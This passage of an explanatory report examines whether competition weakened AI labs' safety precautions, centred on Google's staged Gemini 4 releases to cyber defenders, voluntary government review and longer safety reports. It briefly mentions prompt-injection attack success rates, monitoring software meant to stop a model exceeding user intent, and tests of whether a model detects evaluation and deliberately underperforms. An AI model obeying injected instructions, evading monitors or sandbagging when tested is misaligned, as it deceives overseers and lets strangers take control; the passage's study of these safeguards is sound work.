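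The frameworks have also changed in ways that have little to do with competition. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) highlighted this change. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) had written that it was becoming "even more careful" as its systems advanced.

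### Restricted releases in 2026

Google's handling of Gemini 4 is the strongest evidence that companies in a close race do not always skip precautions. On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to its own staff and to members of its Fairwind Program, which provides AI to organisations that defend computer systems. Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote that abilities at this level required "a phased approach" (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google was still strengthening its safeguards against the model's use for cyberattacks or weapons development.

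Fairwind members get a version without the usual restrictions on hacking, so they can find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers can use even the restricted version. More than 650 organisations had joined by the end of September, including government agencies, hospitals, banks and energy companies. Each has to pass a background check. According to the German site KIberblick, only a member's own security teams may use the model, the member must log how they use it, and nobody may pass the access on.

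Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, but opened Gemini 4 Neon to everyone at once:

| Model | First access outside Google | General release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 0 |

Google's delay in selling Carbon is harder to explain by competition. If Google had cared only about winning customers, it would have sold the model immediately, because its one-point lead might not last. The model also posed a real danger. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them.

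*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) also reported it on 10 November. Customers therefore had Carbon for eight days before Neon came out. Just before Neon's release, Google was less than three weeks behind in released models, compared with ten weeks or more if the lag is counted from Argon.

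Google lost little by restricting Carbon. It could advertise first place from the day of the announcement, and 13 days is a short wait compared with the months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. Google might also have restricted Carbon because it lacked the chips to serve everyone, but this seems less likely because, according to Artificial Analysis, it was offering the model at half price. The identical delays for Argon and Carbon look more like a fixed launch schedule than a test that ends when a model passes, but two cases are too few to be sure.

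Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon on a general index, yet Google released it immediately. This may have been safe if Google had already built the necessary safeguards for Carbon, or if Neon was no better at hacking. The index score does not show whether either was true. If Neon was much better at hacking and Google had added no new protection, the release would suggest that competition had made Google less cautious than it was in October.

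Limiting public access also does not reduce risks inside the company. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon by the end of September, and Google's internal teams had the version without restrictions on hacking. Google did have monitoring software that could stop the model if it went beyond what a user intended.

Some of Google's safety work probably helped it compete. The company reported that serious alerts about misbehaviour in its internal coding systems fell by almost 80% from Argon to Carbon. In a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Argon and none succeeded against Carbon. A business will not let an AI agent handle its email or code if a stranger can take control of it, so rivals have a commercial reason to improve this kind of safety.

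#### Government access before release

Google let the US government examine Argon before release through a voluntary process. If Carbon also went through the 30-day federal review FutureSearch described, and finished it before general release, the review must have begun by 11 October, more than two weeks before Google announced the model. Outside checks may therefore have lasted longer than the 13 days the public could see.

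A review of this kind reduces the pressure to hurry if it applies to every company, because a company that waits does not lose ground to competitors that also have to wait. A voluntary review offers weaker protection, because a company that badly wants to launch can decline to take part, and its rivals may then feel they have to do the same.

#### Longer reports and cancelled models

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with six pages for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation, the possibility that people lose control of the model, and whether Argon could detect that it was being tested and deliberately do badly. It also includes tests by independent outsiders. Google found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process.

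Google's report gives critics far more to check than they had in April 2025, although its length doesn't guarantee its quality and Google was writing about its own product. The race was at least as close in October 2026, so competition alone cannot explain the late model card of 2025. The law had changed between those dates, and California now requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fitted the California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

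The timing suggests, but does not prove, that weak rules were a major cause of the late card, because Argon was also a more dangerous model with more to report, and 60 lawmakers had publicly criticised Google.

Google's cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro is much weaker evidence of caution, because the model was reportedly not good enough to sell. The cancellation suggests that Google would rather release no flagship than a poor one, but not that it would withhold a good one over safety concerns.

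### How to separate the race from other causes

Competition, cost, culture and weak rules can all produce a short test or a late report, but they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | When precautions should be weakest |
|---|---|
| Competition | Close to a rival's launch |
| Cost | For small updates to a familiar model, whatever rivals are doing |
| Culture | At one company more than another, even without a close rival |
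| Weak rules | Wherever nothing sets a minimum, until a new rule arrives |

Competition is a better explanation than cost for how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a new model that handled speech and images, not a small update, and OpenAI launched it the day before Google's conference. For the short tests of 2025, cost is at least as good an explanation as competition, since the Financial Times's sources described them as normal for new models rather than as a response to one launch. For Bard, competition and culture are about equally good explanations.

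As with release dates, the best evidence would be internal records, which would show how long each company had planned to test a model. The lawsuits over GPT-4o could make some of them public. If OpenAI's managers cut the testing period after learning of Google's conference, competition was the cause. If they had planned a one-week test all along, cost or culture is more likely.

Even without leaked messages, outsiders could learn a lot if every safety report gave the dates when testing began and ended. They could compare Google's tests in August 2026, when it was far behind, with its tests in November, when it was close to the lead. They would have to compare models that had changed by similar amounts, because a small update needs less testing than a new generation.

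Dates alone would still not show whether the shorter tests were worse. To find out, an independent group could spend several months studying models that a company had tested for a week, and count the serious faults the company had missed. Finding few would make OpenAI's case for automated testing much stronger, while finding many would mean that the shorter tests had exposed users to faults that longer testing could have caught.
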